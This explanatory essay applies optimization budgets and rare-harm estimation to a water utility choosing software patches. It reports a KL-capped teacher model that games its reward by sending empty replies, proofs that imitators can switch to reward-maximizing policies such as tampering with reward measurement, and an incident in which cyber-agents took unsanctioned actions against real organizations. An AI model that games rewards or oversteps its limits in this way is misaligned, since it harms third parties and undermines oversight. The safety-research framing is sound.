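
Quantilizing whole sequences of patches improves the average patch less than quantilizing each patch separately. Suppose the scores of different patches are independent and normally distributed. If the utility quantilizes each patch with 10 bits, the average patch score rises by about 3.4 standard deviations. If it instead ranks complete sequences of 10,000 patches by total score and picks from the top 0.1%, the average patch score rises by only 0.034 standard deviations, because good and bad patches largely cancel out within each sequence.

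Even so, this is about 14 times the 0.0024 standard deviations gained by giving each patch 0.001 bits. A utility with only 10 bits for the whole deployment would do better to compare complete plans than to divide the bits among individual patches. But with best-of-1000 it would have to know all its jobs in advance and write 1,000 complete plans, or ten million patches, before installing anything.

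### Quantilal control

A quantilal policy is a less wasteful method for problems that fit a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. Each state has a known reward. The quantilal policy extends the quantilizer to this setting by assuming that each state also has an unknown, nonnegative penalty.

The method assumes that the total penalty is a sum over time steps, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards, and that the penalty at each step depends only on the current state. It also requires a limit on the average penalty under a reference policy, such as the engineers' usual way of running the pumps.

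Under this assumption, the expected penalty depends only on how often the policy visits each state, whatever path led there. If a new policy visits no state more than r times as often as the reference policy does, its expected penalty is at most r times the reference's. The proof is the same as for a single decision, with visit frequencies in place of probabilities. Suppose the engineers let a pumping station run at high pressure for one hour in 1,000, and a new policy does so for one hour in 100. If no other state becomes more than ten times as frequent, the expected hidden damage over any period, whether a week or a decade, is at most ten times what the engineers would have caused in that time.

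A quantilal policy maximizes the average reward minus η × r, where η sets how heavily the hidden penalty counts. Linear programming can find such a policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. With geometric discounting, the policy needs no memory of the past, but it may have to randomize its actions. The calculation requires knowing the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state.

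The assumption about cost limits which harms the method can protect against. To cover the burst main that happens only when two patches are both installed, the state would have to record which patches the utility has installed. The state with both patches would then be very rare under the reference policy, and the cap would keep it rare. If harm could depend on any detail of the past, the state would have to contain the entire history. Limiting visits to states would then mean limiting whole sequences, so the utility would again have a total budget of 10 bits for all its decisions.

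### What a cap applies to

People can state a cap per token, per output, per task or for a whole deployment. These numbers are not interchangeable, because bits add up over the tokens of a text and over a series of patches. A cap that looks tiny for one token can allow a very large total over a patch of several hundred tokens.

Research on copyright offers a worked example. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a generative model with a "safe" model that has had no access to a given copyrighted work. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. Copying is then at most 2^k times as likely too. The safe model plays the part of the base distribution, and copying is the harm. (They also consider a version based on KL divergence, which needs further assumptions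 to give a similar bound.)

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorized work half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either work, and it makes no output more than twice as likely as either model does, so it uses 1 bit.

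Vyas and colleagues leave the acceptable k to each application, since copyright protects different amounts of information in, say, poems and images. The values in their own experiments differ widely. For language models with 350 million parameters, the method used an average of about 0.23 bits per token. For an image model, they used a threshold of 500 bits for the whole process of generating an image. They had added enough copies of two images to make up about 2% of the training set, and the threshold separated copies of those images from other outputs. Applying it removed 3.5% of the model's outputs, and a sample of 2,000 images from the filtered model contained no copies.

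A budget of 500 bits would be far too large for the water utility, but it may be acceptable for copying because the base rate is so low. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a given image exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680. Multiplying that by 2^501 still gives less than 2^−7000. This bound does not cover close copies.

The same reasoning applies to text. Over 300 tokens, 0.23 bits per token adds up to about 68 bits. At the experiment's 3.2 bits of entropy per token, a safe model would produce a particular 300-token passage with an estimated probability of about 2^−968, so the bound on copying it is about 2^−900. Vyas and colleagues call this kind of estimate crude because it assumes that averages hold for every prompt.

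Longer patches aren't necessarily less likely to be harmful, because they have room for more versions of the same dangerous pump schedule. If the harm rate stays at one in a billion, a 68-bit cap would not limit how often patches are harmful. The utility should therefore set its cap per patch. A cap of 10 bits on a 300-token patch averages only 0.033 bits per token.

For long outputs, Vyas and colleagues suggest looking at shorter stretches. Ten pages might acceptably contain 100 scattered words from a protected work, but not if all 100 fall within one 200-word passage. A utility could similarly cap the total bits for any group of patches that can interact, such as those for one pumping station. This would be less restrictive than a single cap for the whole deployment, but it would depend on the engineers correctly identifying which patches can interact.

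### What repeated use does to a copyright guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness doesn't protect against repeated use. Near access-freeness requires that no output be more than 2^k times as likely as under a safe model. The proof constructs a model that has stored its training data as a string of bits. When a user names a position in the string, the model returns the correct bit slightly more often than chance. The safe model flips a fair coin, so with k = 0.1 the constructed model can return the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks about the same position 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time, and can recover the whole dataset by repeating this for every position. The construction works for any k above zero, though smaller values require more queries.

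The harm here comes entirely from combining the answers. Each answer is only one bit long, too short to copy anything, but together they reproduce every work in the training data.

Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that is closer to the single-output case. They prompted a protected image model repeatedly and kept the output most similar to a target work. Repetition raised the rate of infringing outputs from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the work's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimized for the attack. Cohen considers this good evidence against the protection method but not conclusive, because the experiments kept a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed k.

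A cap must also hold for every prompt. The two-model method uses more bits on some prompts than on others, and an average of 0.23 bits per token doesn't rule out prompts that use far more. Cohen proves that, with a badly chosen training algorithm, a prompt that only describes a work's ideas can make the combined model reproduce the work word for word.

These results don't contradict the bound for a single output. Both proofs use deliberately bad models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Vyas and colleagues had said that their method cannot guarantee to prevent infringement in all settings.

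Their definition also partly addresses repeated use. Over N queries, a user is at most 2^(Nk) times as likely to end up with a copy as they would be with the safe model. If that user would reproduce a 300-token passage with probability 2^−968 using the safe model, then at k = 0.1 bits per query the chance stays below one in a billion for about the first 9,000 queries. A provider could therefore limit the total bits for each user, although users could get around the limit by pooling their results.

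Cohen instead proposes limiting the training. Differential privacy restricts how much any one item in the training data can change the probability of getting a particular model. Since the restriction applies to the trained model itself, users can query it as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. Suppose a user would copy a work with probability at most β if the model had been trained without it. With the strict form of differential privacy, the user's chance of copying any work is at most about

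e^ε × W × β,

where ε is the privacy parameter and W is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draws on. This has the same form as the utility's bound of 2^k × N × h, but it counts works instead of decisions.

With ε = 5 (7.2 bits) and 200,000 works, a user who would accept a 10% chance of copying needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this example, apparently because he leaves out the factor e^ε. He guesses that a conscientious user could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion. Under the full formula, even one in a billion only just meets the 10% tolerance.

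The theorem also requires that no protected expression appear in more than one training item. Cohen thinks this is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but hopeless for the amount of data needed to train a foundation model from scratch.

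## How can the base harm rate be estimated when harms are rare?

The obvious way to estimate h for the ceiling formula is to draw patches from the checked base distribution, test them and count the harmful ones. If h is one in a billion, a test of a million patches will almost certainly find none. That result would still limit how high h can plausibly be, though it wouldn't prove that h is zero.

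### The cost of a certified bit

If each draw causes harm with probability h, the chance that m independent draws are all harmless is (1 − h)^m, or about e^(−mh) when h is small. This chance drops to 5% when m × h is about 3. Testers who find no harm in m draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that h is at most 3/m. If 3,000 draws are all harmless, for example, the upper bound on h is one in 1,000.

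Putting 3/m in place of h gives the ceiling that a clean test can certify:

k ≤ log2(δ × m / (3 × N)).

For the water utility, with N at 10,000 and δ at 1%, the certified ceiling rises slowly.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on h | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0 bits |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 3.3 bits |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 6.6 bits |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 10 bits |

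Each additional bit doubles the total number of clean tests needed, so the tenth bit adds as many tests as the first nine required together. With best-of-n, the utility needs 300 clean tests for every patch it will draw during the deployment, including the patches it discards. It planned to draw ten million patches, so it again needs 3 billion tests.

These tests must use patches that pass the formal check, so at a pass rate of 10%, the source would have to write 30 billion patches. Human engineers can't write that many, and records of their past work are far too short. Suppose the utility and its neighbours have records of 100,000 checked patches, none of which burst a main. The upper bound on h is then three in 100,000, and even without any selection, the bound on the risk from installing 10,000 patches is 30%.

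If the test finds one harmful patch, the upper bound rises from 3/m to about 4.7/m, which lowers the ceiling by 0.7 bits. The utility can't avoid this by correcting the source and keeping the clean results, because the corrected source produces a different distribution of patches. If the test finds no harmful patches, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% raises the bound from 3/m to 6.9/m, which lowers the ceiling by only 1.2 bits.

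### Where testing runs out

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed optimization budgets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one expected failure, and they add that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

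Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night.

Finding faults, fixing them and projecting the improvement forward may not reduce testing to a practical length. Butler and Finelli tried such a projection with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six rounds of bug removal. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the failure rate and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the 23rd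 bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The exception is a system that makes decisions slowly but is quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target takes only about 1.3 years. The water utility's case is closer to this than to flight control. If a simulator can test a patch in one second, 3 billion tests take 95 years on one machine or five weeks on 1,000.

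But a simulator can only reveal harms that its designers built into it. If they left out pressure surges, as the specification's writers did, three billion clean results would provide no evidence about burst mains. Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must determine whether each result is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. At the utility, an engineer might have to read pressure traces to do this.

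Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) concluded that combining tests with reliability models and evidence of good engineering practice can justify stronger claims than tests alone, but not claims of extremely high reliability for complex software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

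Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This position is also reasonable for people setting optimization budgets. A utility with a good simulator and a cheap source of patches should run the tests, even though an aircraft maker could not.

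### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers usually know something about a source before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without claiming more than they know. They commit to a single statement, such as being 90% sure that h is at most one in ten billion, and then calculate with the worst set of probabilities that fits it. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require them to give a probability for every possible value of h.

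Let θ be their confidence and ε the rate they name. In the worst case, h is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is about 1/m higher. If it were much higher than that, m tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it were closer to ε it would add less to the average. After m clean tests, the average value of h is therefore at most about

ε + (1 − θ) / (e × θ × m),

where e is 2.718. With θ at 90% and ε at one in ten billion, 45 million clean tests bring this average down to one in a billion. That is far fewer than 3 billion, although it limits the average value of h, not its 95% upper bound.

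Most of the reduction in tests comes from the engineers' 90% confidence, which the tests can't confirm. If only 50% confidence was justified, the same result would take about 410 million clean tests. People who use this method should therefore give reasons for their confidence, such as how often similar claims about similar sources turned out to be true.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a second source that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If P(y) and R(y) are the probabilities of output y under the base and the second source, each harmful draw counts as P(y)/R(y) instead of 1, and each harmless draw counts as zero. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the base harm rate h as long as the second source can produce every harmful output that the base can.

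Suppose one patch in a billion switches the pumps too abruptly and bursts a main. The utility adjusts its model so that 1% of patches do this, which makes each such patch ten million times as likely. If the utility then tests 1,000 patches from the adjusted model, about ten are harmful, and each counts as one ten-millionth of a harmful patch. The estimated base rate is 10 × 10^−7 / 1,000, or one in a billion, and it takes 1,000 tests instead of billions.

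The estimate can be far too low if the second source hardly ever produces one kind of harm. Suppose valve errors burst nine mains for every one that pump switching bursts, and the adjusted model makes only pump switching more common. The 1,000 draws will then almost certainly include no valve errors, so the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate and the budget 3.3 bits too large. The results would not reveal the problem, because ten harmful draws look like plenty of data.

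Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating very low output probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens, each of which was the model's top prediction for the next token on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

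Both importance sampling methods search for inputs that lead the model to the target token. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find such an input. The better of these records the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. A sample of n inputs yields n² artificial sets of activations. Importance sampling did best overall, this recombination method came next, and both beat plain sampling.

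Wu and Hilton note that searching for examples can't always work. If a model computed a secure hash of its input, we could estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the hash as random, even though we couldn't find an input that produces it. A harmful patch might be similarly hard to find by searching and still occur by chance.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They first asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

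To estimate these rates with less sampling, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They kept this version close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities or switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000.

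Some of their estimates are much lower, but nobody has checked them. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per question and left out questions where none was harmful. An estimate of five in a trillion for one question therefore relies entirely on the method. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm. Angell and colleagues warn that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm a judge would miss.

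They also found that harm rates depend heavily on wording. They had another model rewrite each question in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. One rewording of the question with the five-in-a-trillion estimate had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. So h should be an average over the job descriptions the system will receive, because a rate measured on one tidy description could be wrong by more bits than the whole budget.

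### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose the utility's simulator reports each patch's peak pressure. The testers choose nine pressure levels so that a tenth of patches reach the lowest, a tenth of those reach the next, and so on up to the ninth, where a main bursts. The probability of a burst is then 0.1^9, or one in a billion.

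At each level, the testers keep the patches that reached it and create new ones by varying them in a way that preserves the proportions of the base distribution. With 1,000 patches per level, they need only 9,000 simulations. If the new patches are as good as independent draws, the typical error is about 30%, which moves the budget by less than half a bit. But systematic errors multiply, so if the testers underestimate the probability of each of the nine steps by a quarter, the final estimate is 13 times too low and the budget is 3.7 bits too large.

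The method also needs a score that rises as patches get closer to causing harm. It would find a patch that bursts a main through excessive pressure, because other patches raise the pressure by smaller amounts. It could easily miss a patch that confuses two units of measurement, because ordinary patches don't get gradually closer to that mistake.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problems. Instead of searching for text, the method moves step by step through the model's internal activations until the target token ranks highest. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, and putting zero into the formula would give an unlimited budget.

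Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment. They compared the unadjusted estimates using a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero and that users can set to weight underestimates more or less heavily.

When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it usually overestimates. Splitting was closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were much too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the simple distribution they fitted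 to the activations.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to texts the model is still generating. At set points, the researchers sort the unfinished texts into groups, copy texts in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. Each text carries a weight, and the copies share the weight of the group they came from, so the choice of groups affects only the variance of the final estimate and doesn't bias it.

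They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic ending about 12 times in a million. Each run used 14,336 samples, and plain sampling with that many would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. In the best settings, the average over 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate. This agreement is partly luck, because estimates from single runs had a spread of 20 to 29 in a million, larger than the rate itself, so an average of 40 could easily be off by a quarter. The reference rate is also uncertain, since it came from about a million plain samples, which would have contained only about 13 toxic stories.

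The best settings needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. But when Liu and colleagues grouped texts only by how toxic they already were, the method did worse than plain sampling, because early text gives little sign of how a story will end. Grouping early text by the model's internal activations and switching to the toxicity score later worked better.

Their method also helps people who are still deciding what counts as harm. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. Rescoring the same samples gave estimates within 15% of the new rate, while two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. A utility that later adds a new kind of damage to its list could likewise rescore its old samples if it had recorded enough about each patch.

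### Extrapolating from the tail of a score

Testers can also measure how quickly high scores become rare and extrapolate. Suppose one patch in 100 pushes the pressure above 12 bar, one in 1,000 above 13 bar, and one in 10,000 above 14 bar. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each additional bar, one patch in a billion exceeds 19 bar, the pressure at which a main bursts. The utility could measure the first three points with perhaps 100,000 simulations.

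The result depends on the slope of the trend. If pressures above 14 bar instead become ten times as rare with every additional 1.25 bar, one patch in 100 million bursts a main, and the ceiling falls by 3.3 bits. The trend could also change at pressures for which there are no data, for example if relief valves that hold at 14 bar fail at 16.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how often language models would misbehave in a large deployment by extrapolating from 100 to 1,000 test queries. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful response and converted it into the score −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring at least that high, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory,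 the statistics of maximums, suggests that such a line should fit the tail under fairly general conditions.

One study tested forecasts about instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Its forecasts of the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

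The forecast closest to what a budget setter needs is the probability that any query in the deployment leads to harm. Jones and colleagues forecast this from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. An error of that size in h would change the budget by 4.3 bits. Their average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word, but that behaviour was much more common.

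They extrapolated at most about three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets and assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. For the utility, three orders of magnitude is the gap between 3 million tests and 3 billion. Extrapolation might cover that gap, but it would leave an uncertainty of several bits in a budget of ten bits.

These experiments don't yet support an estimated harm rate of one in a billion for software patches. Researchers have checked estimates that low only for single tokens from tiny models. For complete texts, they have checked rates down to about one in 100,000. If the utility could establish only that rate, it would have no budget for 10,000 patches and 3.3 bits for 100 patches. These methods could therefore be useful sooner for short deployments than for long ones.

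### Harms that nobody can test for

Some harms don't appear in a test because they take years to develop or occur only at scale. A patch that saves on treatment chemicals might make the water slightly acidic and corrode the city's pipes over a decade. A patch that runs the pumps when electricity is cheapest might be harmless at one station but overload the grid if 200 stations install it.

Engineers can break a rare harm into parts they can measure. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back through the events that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and add the probabilities of routes that could each cause the harm alone.

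Suppose one checked patch in 100,000 makes the water acidic, the alarm misses one such case in 100, and the yearly pipe inspection misses one in 100. The probability of widespread corrosion is then one in a billion per patch. Estimating the three rates separately takes 300,000 sampled patches with no acidity and about 300 trials each for the alarm and the inspection, far fewer than the 3 billion tests needed to measure widespread corrosion directly. However, if each rate has its own 95% bound, the guaranteed confidence that all three bounds hold is only about 85%.

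The multiplication assumes that the alarm and the inspection fail independently. If acidic water also damages the alarm's sensor, so that it misses half the cases, corrosion becomes 50 times as likely and the ceiling falls by 5.6 bits. Butler and Finelli criticize the same assumption in software that runs several separately written versions of a program and takes a vote. They argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because the joint failures that testers would need to observe are too rare.

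A fault tree also includes only the routes its authors thought of. Someone has to judge how much to add for the rest, and experts can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose three engineers put h at one in ten billion, one in a billion and one in ten million. The ordinary average of their estimates is 34 in a billion, which gives a ceiling of 4.9 bits. Averaging the logarithms gives 2.2 in a billion and a ceiling of 8.9 bits. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is correct, because the most pessimistic estimate accounts for nearly all the risk.

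Judgement like this is weak evidence, but leaving a harm out of h because nobody can test for it amounts to setting its rate to zero. The utility should at least ask each engineer for their reasons before they hear the others' numbers, and check how well the engineers estimate rates the utility already knows.

### Upper bound or mean

A tenfold error in h changes the budget by 3.3 bits, and the consequences depend on the direction of the error. If the utility assumes a rate ten times too low, the bound on its risk rises from 1% to 10%. If it assumes a rate ten times too high, it will choose among 100 patches when it could have chosen among 1,000, so some jobs will go worse but no extra mains will burst.

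In principle, the formula should use the mean of h, even though this asymmetry seems to favour an upper bound. δ is a probability of harm, and uncertainty about h is part of that probability. If engineers assign a probability to each possible value of h, the overall chance of serious harm is at most N × 2^k times the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities.

The mean can allow more bits than the 95% upper bound, or fewer. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that h is one in a billion and think there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten million. The mean allows 6.5 bits, while the 95% upper bound is one in ten million and allows only 3.3. Now suppose they are 96% sure of one in a billion and give a 4% chance to one in 100,000. The 95% upper bound is one in a billion, which allows 10 bits, while the mean allows only 1.3. But if the 4% case is true, 10 bits could make a burst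 main almost certain, so the total risk could be about 5%, five times what the utility tolerates.

Clean tests don't determine the mean. If engineers start by treating all values of h as equally likely, the mean after m clean tests is about 1/m. If they start 90% sure that h is practically zero, the conservative calculation gives about 0.04/m. The budgets differ by 4.6 bits although the test results are the same. The average output of a sampling method can't replace the mean, because a run that finds no harm gives an estimate of zero.

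When h comes from tests or sampling, the utility should therefore use an upper bound, unless it can defend its starting beliefs to the people who bear the risk. The confidence level should be much higher than 95%, since a 5% chance of passing a source that is too dangerous is large beside a 1% tolerance. The utility could reserve 0.1% for that mistake and 0.9% for harm during the deployment. It would then need 7.7 billion clean tests instead of 3 billion to make patches up to 1,000 times as likely, about 1.4 bits' worth of extra testing. (Conformal policy control would avoid the choice by calibrating the budget on data without an estimate of h.)

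When h comes from expert judgement, the mean is a better choice than an upper percentile. The percentile ignores how bad the cases above it are, and for harms that nobody can test, those cases may account for most of the risk.

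## What if the base distribution is less safe than assumed?

A selection budget multiplies whatever harm the base distribution contains. The water utility's 10-bit budget assumes a harm rate of one in a billion, and that rate has to hold for the source the utility actually draws from. Patches written by careful engineers might meet it, but patches from a model trained on their work, a commercial model with a clean record, or a mixture of several models might not.

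Engineers are the easiest of these to trust, since they only have to avoid the harm in question and can be mediocre in other ways. But a utility that can afford only three drafts of each patch would get just 1.6 bits of optimization from best-of-n, so it would probably train a model to imitate its engineers and sample patches from the model.

### Why an imitator can be far from the people it imitates

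Training pushes an imitator to give high probability to what people did, but it does much less to remove small probabilities from things people never do. Suppose the engineers never write a patch that disables the pressure alarm, but one in every 1,000 of the imitator's patches does. The KL divergence from the engineers to the imitator, which training is designed to reduce, is only 0.0014 bits, because the mistake takes 0.1% of the probability away from patches the engineers do write. The divergence from the imitator to the engineers is infinite, because the imitator does something the engineers never do.

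A budget measured from the imitator doesn't account for this difference. A system that copies the imitator exactly uses no bits and still disables the alarm once in 1,000 patches, and a system that uses 10 bits could disable it every time. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that a system can be as close as you like to an imitator that is itself close to the humans, yet infinitely far from the humans.

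More data would make such patches rarer in familiar jobs. In new situations, a good imitator must still give some probability to many things the engineers would never do, because it has too little data to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues prove how much room this leaves for such actions, using an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the engineers' behaviour. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitator updates the weights on the engineers' past actions by Bayes' rule.

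For every program in the list, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as two reservoirs running dry on the same day, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The engineers' records can't change that ratio, because they don't include the event and both programs predict everything in them equally well. Once the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-maximizing policy a probability of at least 2^−Δ, so a system can follow that policy from then on using about Δ bits of its optimization budget in total.

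Δ is the combined length of the shortest programs that describe the reward, the event and one number needed in the search for a policy, plus a small constant for the search itself. It doesn't depend on how safe the engineers were or how long the system runs. The KL limit for the system's whole lifetime would have to be below Δ to rule out near-maximal reward. More data raises Δ only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this slow growth by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

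Near-maximal reward is dangerous if an agent can reach it only by taking control of how people measure its reward. At the utility, that could mean tampering with the simulator that calculates electricity bills.

Replacing the KL limit with a selection budget doesn't remove the problem, because the same proof shows that no sequence of actions becomes more than about 2^Δ times as likely as under the imitator. A utility that allows 10 bits for each of 10,000 patches allows 100,000 bits in all, which could easily exceed Δ. A cap on each patch might still block the switch if one action needed most of the bits. The ceiling formula still holds, but h must include the probability that the imitator behaves like a twin. If Δ were 20 bits and the twin's behaviour harmful, h would be about one in a million after the event and the utility's ceiling would be zero. Tests on past jobs wouldn't reveal this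 risk, because the event hasn't happened in any of them.

Like the theorem about heavy-tailed scores, this one shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, but training might not find it. Language models are also far from ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

In one experiment, Mixtral-8x7B, an old open model, played both the teacher and the student in a conversation. The teacher was then trained with a reward for how positive the student's replies were, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1. A hard cap limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

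The teacher learned to send empty replies, the student then did the same, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on the first few replies, and each later empty reply used almost none of it. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

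If one training conversation in 22,000 had such a silent teacher, a system that always behaved like that would be about 10 nats from the training data. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are that common. If they're right, the teacher that stayed within 10 nats of the imitating model was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data.

In longer conversations, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though the same total budget allowed less divergence per token. This supports setting limits for a whole output or deployment. The experiment didn't test Cohen and colleagues' claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. It did show that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely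 show.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible description of the engineers gives it. If three descriptions put a patch at 3%, 2% and zero, the imitator uses zero. Its probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a human to decide. If the true description is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives a patch more probability than the engineers do, so any cap measured from the imitator also holds when measured from the engineers. In theory, its requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

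### A deployed model with a clean record

The utility could instead use a commercial model that has never caused an accident, but that record covers only particular tasks and conditions, and capable models can behave much worse in others.

The clearest evidence comes from the August 2026 *Incident Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately disabled the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

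Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. None of those ten is known to have done real damage, so counting them all as serious harms is too harsh. On that count, the risk from a single unselected run would be eight times the utility's 1% tolerance, and the ceiling for 10,000 decisions would be −16 bits. But even if only one such run in 1,000 caused serious harm, the ceiling would be −6 bits. The utility would have a budget above zero only if fewer than one in 82,000 such runs caused serious harm.

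The rate also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, which shows only that their combined rate is probably below 7%.

Circumstances matter as much as the choice of model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed one Mythos 5 run from a particular point, the model began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A base that is safe on average may therefore be very unsafe once a job has started to go wrong.

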